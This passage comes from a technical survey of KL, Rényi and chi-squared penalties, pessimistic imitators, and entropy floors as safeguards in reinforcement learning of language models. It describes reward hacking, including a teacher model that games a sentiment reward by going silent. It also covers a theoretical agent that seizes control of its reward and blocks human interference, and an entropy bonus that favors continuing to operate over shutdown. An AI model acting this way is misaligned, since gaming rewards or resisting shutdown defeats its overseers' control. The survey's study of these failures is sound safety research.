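The same paper has a more encouraging theorem for the case where V and X are both light-tailed and independent, so the size of the error doesn't depend on how good the answer is. If V also has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's average true utility grows without limit as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and natural ways to weaken the assumption fail. For example, it is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true utility. In their counterexample, true utility V has a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. Almost every very high score belongs to an answer with V between −1 and 1, because only those answers have errors that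 can raise their scores. Demanding ever higher scores therefore cannot raise the average true utility above 1.

The tails also matter for methods that don't use KL divergence, such as quantilizers. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of a quantilizer's choices falls back to the reference average as its fraction q shrinks. The limit on expected cost still holds.

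To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Both models scored random token sequences, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

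This is reassuring for these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward is also evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as training continued. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because error and utility are dependent, since people may dislike the features that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they argue, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

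### Bounding the reward or changing the divergence

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but only if the bound applies to each answer. Suppose the bound instead applies to the average, so that training maximizes σ(E[U]) minus the KL divergence, where σ is the sigmoid and E[U] is the average reward. In the 1/t² example, a policy can bring σ(E[U]) almost to its maximum of 1 with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. After that, it can gain almost nothing except by reducing the divergence, so Kwa and colleagues expect all near-optimal policies to have about the same true utility as the reference policy.

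If the sigmoid applies to each reward before averaging, as in PAR, a reward of a million counts as at most 1. Getting that reward once in 100,000 answers then adds at most 0.00001 to the average. The distinction between applying the bound before and after averaging also came up in the case of Armstrong's paperclip agent.

Limiting each reward to a fixed range is harmful when extreme rewards reflect real differences in outcome. A stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

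Another repair keeps the reward and replaces the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence,

D_α(π‖π₀) = log(E_π₀[(π/π₀)^α]) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as its order α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. Limiting the divergence at an order in between is therefore a compromise between a KL budget and a ratio cap. In the 1/t² example, the new policy makes a one-in-a-trillion event 10⁷ times as likely. For α = 2, the average inside the logarithm is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹² + 1 = 101, so the divergence is 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times the KL divergence.

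Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ above 0, but not the heavier 1/t² tail. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks that search for high-scoring tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards. These penalties also kept the proxy reward more in line with a gold reward than a KL penalty did.

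Developers can also correct the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes it to be pessimistic, much as conservative Q-learning lowers value estimates. PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one when it used an ordinary reward model, but it did better without the penalty when it used the pessimistic one. This fits the view that the penalty mainly compensates for answers that the reward model overrates, and hinders PPO when there are few such answers.

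### When the reference policy is an imitation

Even with a good divergence measure, designers may not trust the reference policy. A language model's reference policy usually comes from training on human text, so it predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine what happens when training keeps a model close to such an imitator.

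Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 0.5 percent of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is −log 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from that policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If the trained policy is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat, it can take the action 30 percent of the time.

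An imitator has good reason to leave some probability on such actions in an unfamiliar situation, because it lacks the data to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen. It averages the predictions of these explanations, giving more weight to those that fit the data and to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's initial weight.

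For any explanation of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until some event happens, and then do whatever maximizes a particular utility function. Until the event happens, both explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of about one in a million to people switching entirely to maximizing that utility function. A trained policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 · log 2, or about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

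The theorem shows that whenever an event happens for the first time, some policy can come as close as desired to the maximum utility within a limited KL budget. The budget depends on a small constant and the lengths of the descriptions of the event, the utility function, and a number that encodes the target utility. It doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or whether the people would ever behave that way. In the 20-bit example, a Rényi divergence of any order is also at most 14 nats, because no sequence of actions becomes more than about a million times as likely.

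More training data helps very little. As more data comes in, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with driverless cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The danger depends on what achieving maximum utility involves. The main concern is an agent that can secure permanently high rewards by taking control of its reward and preventing people from interfering. A utility function that sums rewards has a very short description, so the upper bound on the divergence is low.

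Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. With a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, training raises the probability only of actions that maximize utility, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy, but an imitator assigns zero probability to few actions.

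### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

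A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher never learned anything. The alternative was a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. This budget rose gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. Empty replies left room for many more replies, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't guarantee empty replies or change the spacing, but it used nearly all its budget to make them more likely.

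GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimized teacher in every pairing.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model against 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

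Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contains several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. The average divergence per token can therefore mislead. A limit of 20 nats over 256 tokens is about 0.08 nats per token, which could describe either slight changes in wording throughout or a teacher who goes silent at the start and stays silent.

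In longer conversations, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones when the total budget was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. This happened even though spreading the same budget over a longer conversation lowers the divergence per token, which might be expected to make the teacher behave more like the reference model. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence.

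They also argue that the teacher was further from human behavior than its budget suggests. If it had stayed within 10 nats of the real source of the training data, roughly one in e¹⁰, or 22,000, such conversations would have to include a teacher who answers everything with silence, which they find implausible.

The experiment supports the claim that training can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence. The theorem also relies on the best way to earn reward usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test. Mixtral differs from the idealized imitator, and the sentiment reward was easy to exploit. There were only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned too little.

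### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the explanations with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

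If the set of explanations includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, and any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and a policy with finite divergence from the imitator can't take it.

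If the truth is among the explanations considered, designers can make the set wide enough to include it with any desired probability below 1. A wider set means more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number.

Nobody can yet build this imitator for a language model. Computing it exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. A collection of separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation. The design also needs people available to answer questions, and a system that stays close to human behavior may achieve less than a superhuman one could.

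### Small changes that lead to different situations

The teacher's transcript became unusual because its early silences shaped what followed. In many other environments, a policy can reach very different situations without any single choice looking unusual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A controller gives insulin, and the proxy reward favors lower insulin costs. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has a similar distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

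For example, a machine might run until a mistake permanently breaks it. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is 0.01 percent per step under the reference policy and 0.02 percent under the trained policy. The KL divergence is then 0.00004 nats per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, the discounted share of time the machine spends running falls from 50 to 33 percent. If mistakes were ten times rarer under both policies and the horizon were ten times longer, the shares would stay the same and the divergence per step would be ten times smaller, but the total KL divergence would remain about 0.2 nats.

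Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers penalties on the average divergence between a policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's, for a large family of divergences that includes KL, and with any fixed rule for scaling the penalty. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

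They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the situations it encounters and the actions it takes over time, with later steps counting for less. In the machine example, the occupancy measure directly shows the drop from 50 to 33 percent.

### The chi-squared bound

Their guarantee rests on the modest assumption that the proxy reward is r-correlated, which means that its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above 0, across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When training maximized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited forever.

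Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. Nearly every proxy is hackable under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing proxies.

The bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average probability ratio minus 1:

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = E_μ[μ/μ₀] − 1.

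Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies. If the trained policy raises the share of a situation from one in a million to 1 percent and keeps the relative proportions of all other situations the same, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), so it penalizes rare events in a similar way to the chi-squared divergence.

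With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the theorem states that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far its mean can move under a new policy to √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. Unlike Pinsker's inequality, this argument requires only finite variances, not a maximum reward.

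When r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.73)/0.8 = 0.33 if χ² is 1.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. The theorem also requires that the trained policy never enter a situation that the reference policy never visits. In some environments the bound can't rise above zero even though a better policy exists, so the safe choice is to stay with the reference policy.

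### What the penalties achieved

The theorem is a reason to train on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' situations and actions apart. They estimate the probability ratio from its output and use that estimate to adjust the reward for PPO.

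The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
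| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | Same as on actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. In traffic, a KL penalty on actions already achieved most of the possible gain. Comparing occupancy isn't always better, since a chi-squared penalty that compared only the situations, without the actions, reached −2.18 in traffic, barely above the reference policy.

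For chatbots, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent in the usual setup, where a model receives a prompt and writes one answer. The KL divergences are equal even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The chatbot results therefore compare only KL with chi-squared. The 0.13 difference in reward is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared raises the reward. The chi-squared results did vary less. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between action and occupancy penalties to matter more for models that use tools or hold long conversations, because the next situation then also depends on how the outside world responds.

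They also selected the best coefficients using the true reward, which designers don't have in practice. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which would make it less risky to choose one without the true reward.

### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown and prepare for the worst one. They consider every reward function with correlation r to the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever is least favorable to it. For a given policy, the worst possible true gain has an exact formula:

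r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This bound is slightly higher than the earlier one because it doesn't penalize the divergence that any policy needs to raise the proxy reward. In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² of 1.5, it guarantees a true gain of 0.38 instead of 0.33.

Liu and colleagues also found a gap between the original theorem and its implementation. Policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some situations that the reference policy never visited, where neither guarantee applies. In the traffic environment, the policy spent about 0.04 percent of its time in such situations. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the discriminator, which had not been trained enough to detect them. Training it longer halved that share, and Liu and colleagues' own method reduced it to zero.

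The next table gives rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, so the reference policy scores 0. The worst-case figures exclude runs that entered unvisited situations.

| Environment | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
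| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The new method greatly improves the worst case but lowers true reward in the traffic and chatbot environments. Its worst cases are all still below zero, so the guarantee allows a policy worse than the reference policy in all four environments. The true rewards were above zero in all four, which suggests that the worst reward functions are far from what designers intended.

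Knowing more about the true reward can make the guarantee positive. In one variant, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. The worst case then rose to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When they tested the same policies on rewards that included a feature missing from training, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

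Both methods depend on r, which designers can't measure without access to the true reward. Setting r too high makes training rely too much on the proxy. In traffic, a policy trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of −95,100 when the actual correlation was 0.3, compared with −268 for one trained with r = 0.3. Setting r very low can also hurt, because the policy then guards against rewards that no designer would intend. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about the correlation.

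## Entropy floors

An entropy floor limits how predictable a policy can become. Unlike a divergence penalty, it doesn't need a reference policy. Designers use entropy floors mainly to keep a system exploring, since a system that always makes the same choice can't discover a better one.

### Why reward training lowers entropy

The entropy of a policy π in a given situation is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a),

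where the sum covers the available actions. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.33, with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06, and when one action is certain it is 0.

If one action earns more than all the others, the policy with the highest average reward always takes it and has zero entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an update lowers entropy when the actions that do better than expected are already likely, and raises it when they are unlikely. Suppose a model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. If A is correct, entropy falls from the first update. If B is correct, entropy rises until the two answers are equally likely, then falls. Pretrained models often favor the correct answer already, so entropy usually falls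 from the start.

When entropy falls to near zero, researchers call it entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a math model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO. Its average entropy per token soon fell from about 0.25 nats to near zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. Verma (2026) reports a slower decline in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors. The entropy of Verma's search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the likelier option would have risen from about 95 to 99 percent.

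Entropy collapse also stops learning. As a model's answers to a prompt become alike, they earn the same reward. GRPO subtracts the mean reward from each answer's reward, so the result is zero for every answer and the rewards provide no training signal.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested what drives the collapse. Their model's entropy started at about 0.37 nats and ended at 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. It ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens from answers that did at least as well as average, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens from answers that did no better than average. Reusing each batch of answers for more updates made the collapse worse, and so did less varied training data.

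### Bonuses, targets and built-in floors

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds α · H(π) to the objective, with a fixed coefficient α. The bonus doesn't set a minimum, because the entropy it preserves depends on the size of the rewards. If two actions earn 1 and 0 and α is 0.5, the best policy takes the worse action 12 percent of the time. If the rewards double, that falls to 1.8 percent.

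An adaptive target replaces the fixed coefficient with a desired level. The standard example is soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous control that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It maximizes reward subject to

average over situations of H(π) ≥ H₀,

and adjusts α during training with the Lagrangian method, so the policy can still miss the target along the way. The target also covers only the average. Jin and colleagues tried a similar controller on their language model, with the starting entropy as the threshold. Entropy first dropped sharply, then climbed back and fluctuated around the threshold.

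The entropy of a continuous action can be negative. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is below zero when w is less than 1. Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, set SAC's entropy target to −0.5 nats per action dimension. This is the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval of width 0.61, when the full range runs from −1 to 1.

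Kang and colleagues also proposed ERA, which builds an entropy floor into the network's output layer. A robot controller often draws each joint's movement from a normal distribution, whose entropy is log σ + 1.42, where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose there are two joints, the largest allowed σ is 1, and the floor is 1.84 nats. With both joints at the maximum, the entropy is 2.84 nats, which is 1 nat above the floor. The network controls only how this 1-nat reduction is divided between the joints, so it can make one joint more precise only by making the other less precise. If it assigns 0.7 to the first joint and 0.3 to the second, the standard deviations become 0.50 and 0.74.

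The entropy floor is a proven minimum in every situation and throughout training, but the proof applies to the full normal distribution. Robots can only move within a limited range, and cutting the distribution off at those limits lowers its entropy. The proof therefore covers the final actions only if the floor includes a large enough extra allowance. Kang and colleagues set this allowance to zero in their main control experiments, where it made little difference and the measured entropy stayed stable. When they limited the range in a different way, a learned allowance grew explosively and training collapsed.

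They proved a similar minimum for a choice among a fixed set of options and tested it on image classification. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used a floor of 1.2 nats, which prevents a classifier from giving any class a probability above about 88 percent. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 74.75 to 75.44 percent. A classifier reports only its most probable class, so the cap on its probability doesn't change the answer. But a policy that samples its actions will choose less probable ones more often because of the floor.

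The language model version of ERA has a much weaker guarantee because it changes only the model's updates, not its outputs. When entropy is too low, it calculates the update for above-average answers as if the model were even more certain than it is, which pushes the model back toward variety. The proof of a minimum entropy needs five assumptions, including that entropy already has a positive lower limit at some point during training.

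### Closeness to randomness

With n available actions, entropy and KL divergence are related by

H(π) = log n − KL(π‖uniform),

where "uniform" is the policy that picks every action with probability 1/n. A floor of h nats is therefore the same thing as a cap of log n − h on the KL divergence from uniformly random choice. An entropy floor is a divergence limit whose reference policy is a random one.

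An entropy floor does not constrain which actions the policy prefers. An assistant that refuses a dangerous request 98 percent of the time has the same entropy as one that complies 98 percent of the time, although the KL divergence between them is 3.7 nats. A trusted policy that always refuses has zero entropy and would violate any floor above zero.

In a choice between two actions, an entropy floor of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of the less likely action at or above about 2 percent. If that action is a mistake and the choice comes up 100 times, the chance of making the mistake at least once is at least 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a floor of about 0.001 nats, which would barely constrain the choice.

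An entropy floor does not force a policy to take dangerous actions if there are enough acceptable ones. With two acceptable actions and one dangerous one, a policy can split its choices evenly between the acceptable two, which gives 0.69 nats of entropy, and never take the dangerous one. The floor is therefore most dangerous in situations with only one acceptable action.

### Where the randomness goes

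Grammar and spelling often leave only one reasonable next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a floor of 0.1 nats on such a token forces an error at least 0.6 percent of the time, even if the model spreads its errors evenly over all the wrong tokens. Over 500 such tokens, that is about three errors. Kang and colleagues avoided putting a floor on every token because one wrong token can corrupt the rest of an answer.

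An average floor avoids the problem but controls much less. Suppose the entropy of a 100-token reply must average 0.1 nats per token. The model can put 1 nat into each of ten harmless word choices, such as "big," "large" or "huge," and have no randomness in the other 90 tokens. The token that decides whether the model agrees to a request can be among those 90.

Methods for language models therefore try to select the tokens that matter. The language model version of ERA measures entropy only over the 20 percent of an answer's tokens where the model is least certain, and lets the rest become almost deterministic. The answer could often take a different direction at these uncertain tokens. Verma found that reinforcement learning also mostly changes the model's probabilities at high-entropy tokens. Across 2,048 tokens of math answers, the 10 percent with the highest entropy accounted for 70 percent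 of the change.

Covariance methods instead select the tokens that lower entropy the most when reinforced. These tokens were much more likely than average and belonged to answers that did much better than average. Clip-Cov removes some of them from the update, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them. In Verma's most stable run, Clip-Cov affected only about 2 tokens in 10,000.

Neither kind of rule depends on a token's consequences. If a model is already certain that it should delete a file, the token for that decision is outside the most uncertain fifth, and nothing maintains the probability of the alternative.

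### Clip thresholds

PPO's clip thresholds have a large effect on entropy, although the clip was not designed to control it. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every probability ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the new entropy is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the old one. The lower limit holds because the new policy is then a mixture of the old policy, with weight 1 − ε, and some other policy, and a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies. With ε = 0.2, each round could still remove a fifth of the entropy, which would leave about 11 percent after ten rounds. PPO's clip doesn't keep every ratio in range, so entropy can fall below even this limit.

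Symmetric thresholds also favor likely tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 0.01 probability can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit depend on the token's probability, with more room for unlikely tokens and less for likely ones. One of the paper's controllers switches to these limits when entropy falls to 20 percent of its starting value, and to entropy-lowering limits when entropy gets too high.

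Jin and colleagues compared several settings on the same model. The table gives the final entropy, the average accuracy on five math tests, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Setting | Ratio limits | Final entropy | Accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
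| Lower limit reduced | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit raised | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Clip-Higher left the model with 30 times as much entropy as GRPO did but changed its accuracy by only one point. It did help find a correct answer when the model had many attempts.

### Numerical precision

The number format can also determine whether entropy rises or falls. Training software often rounds the logarithms of probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits, before it computes the ratio. Even if the rounding errors in the logarithms average to zero, they raise the average ratio. If the true ratio is 1, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in its logarithm (typical errors are smaller) turn it into 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. Petrenko and colleagues found that the rounded ratios reached the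 upper limit more often than the exact ones and the lower limit less often, which has the opposite effect to Clip-Higher.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Entropy collapsed with the usual settings, but rose rapidly when they stopped rounding the logarithms and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format. They suspect that numerical errors caused some of the collapses that others reported.

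### Effects on accuracy

Xu and colleagues compared the main remedies on six math tests. Their own method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the two groups so that they cancel. If the lowering updates add up to 3 and the raising ones to 1, it multiplies the lowering updates by 0.5 and the raising ones by 1.5, so both total 1.5. The last column gives the share of problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

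| Method | Entropy during training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Collapsed | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapsed | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | Grew out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-Higher | Oscillated | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| OPEFO | Stable | 52.4% | 62.4% |

The entropy bonus raised average accuracy but made the model worse at finding at least one solution across many attempts, which is what exploration should improve. Verma also had trouble with an entropy bonus. Small coefficients let entropy collapse, and large ones made the search agent produce noise, because noise earned the bonus. Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse. Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 nats until step 750.

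High entropy isn't necessary for high accuracy, though. GRPO with one update per batch did slightly better than Clip-Higher in Xu and colleagues' tests, even though its entropy collapsed. Verma's agent became more accurate on two sets of factual questions while its entropy slowly fell. Jin and colleagues found that the relationship varies by task. During math training, higher entropy was associated with somewhat better accuracy on AIME 2024 and much worse accuracy on a coding test, but had almost no relationship with accuracy on AIME 2025.

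Other results favor keeping entropy up. ERA raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 12.3 to 16.9 percent, or about one and a half more of the 30 problems, and raised the average over six math tests from 45.7 to 50.2 percent. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with more entropy over the whole of training usually ended up more accurate, especially on AppWorld. When they trained models on one task and then another, those that had lost their entropy to GRPO learned the second task poorly.

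### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

The best theoretical case for entropy as a safety measure comes from *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022). The paper proves that a policy trained to maximize reward plus entropy also does well under the worst of a certain set of changes to the reward or to the environment's dynamics.

A single choice among n actions shows how this works for rewards. Suppose an adversary can replace each reward r(a) with another reward r̃(a), as long as the plain average of exp((r − r̃)/α) over the actions is at most 1. To lower some rewards, it must then raise others. The lowest average reward it can force on a policy is

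E_π[r] − α · KL(π‖uniform).

This equals the average reward plus α · H(π), minus the constant α · log n. Maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus therefore gives the best worst case. With two actions and α = 1, a policy that always picks the same action can lose up to 0.69, while a policy that picks each action half the time loses nothing.

The condition on the adversary also limits what the result covers, because no single reward can fall by more than α · log n. For α = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 0.12. If a reward model scores a hacked answer 4 points too high, the error is far larger than the theorem covers. The theorem also doesn't cover a change that lowers every reward at once. For changes in dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the policy must maximize entropy plus a modified reward based on the logarithm of the original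 one. A policy that meets an entropy floor without maximizing this kind of objective gets neither guarantee.

Maximizing entropy can also lead a policy away from the best behavior. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Chang and Gao find that methods that maximize entropy can fail on control problems that require precise actions, even when other algorithms learn to solve them.

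Consider a robot that can cross a narrow bridge or an open field, each in three steps. The bridge gives a reward of 1 but has only one safe action at each step. The field gives a reward of 0.5 and has ten equally good actions at each step. With α = 0.2, the field adds an entropy bonus of 3 × 0.2 × log 10 = 1.38, for a total of 1.88. The robot will choose the field about 99 percent of the time, although the bridge's reward is twice as large. A designer might welcome this, since the field also leaves more room for error. But if the bridge led to a safe shutdown and the field to many ways of continuing to operate, the same bonus would favor continuing over shutting down.

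### Evidence about safety

The experiments on reasoning models mostly measure accuracy and exploration, which don't show whether a floor prevents harmful behavior. Jin and colleagues came closest to measuring safety when they tested for overconfidence. Before training, their model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, and an entropy penalty worsened it.

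That is a reason to monitor entropy in systems that hand uncertain cases to a person. An entropy floor would not necessarily help such a system, because it can make a model less confident in its correct answers too. The system relies on the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, which an entropy floor does not constrain.

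## Capping activations along a direction

Activation capping targets a particular kind of behavior, whereas an entropy floor limits how concentrated a model's choices can be, whatever they are. Researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the behavior they want from the behavior they don't, then stop the activations from moving too far along it. They apply the cap while the trained model generates text, so the model needs no further training.

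The main example is *The Assistant Axis*, a paper on the persona that a chatbot normally adopts. Christina Lu and colleagues posted it in January 2026 and later presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference.

### Extracting the direction

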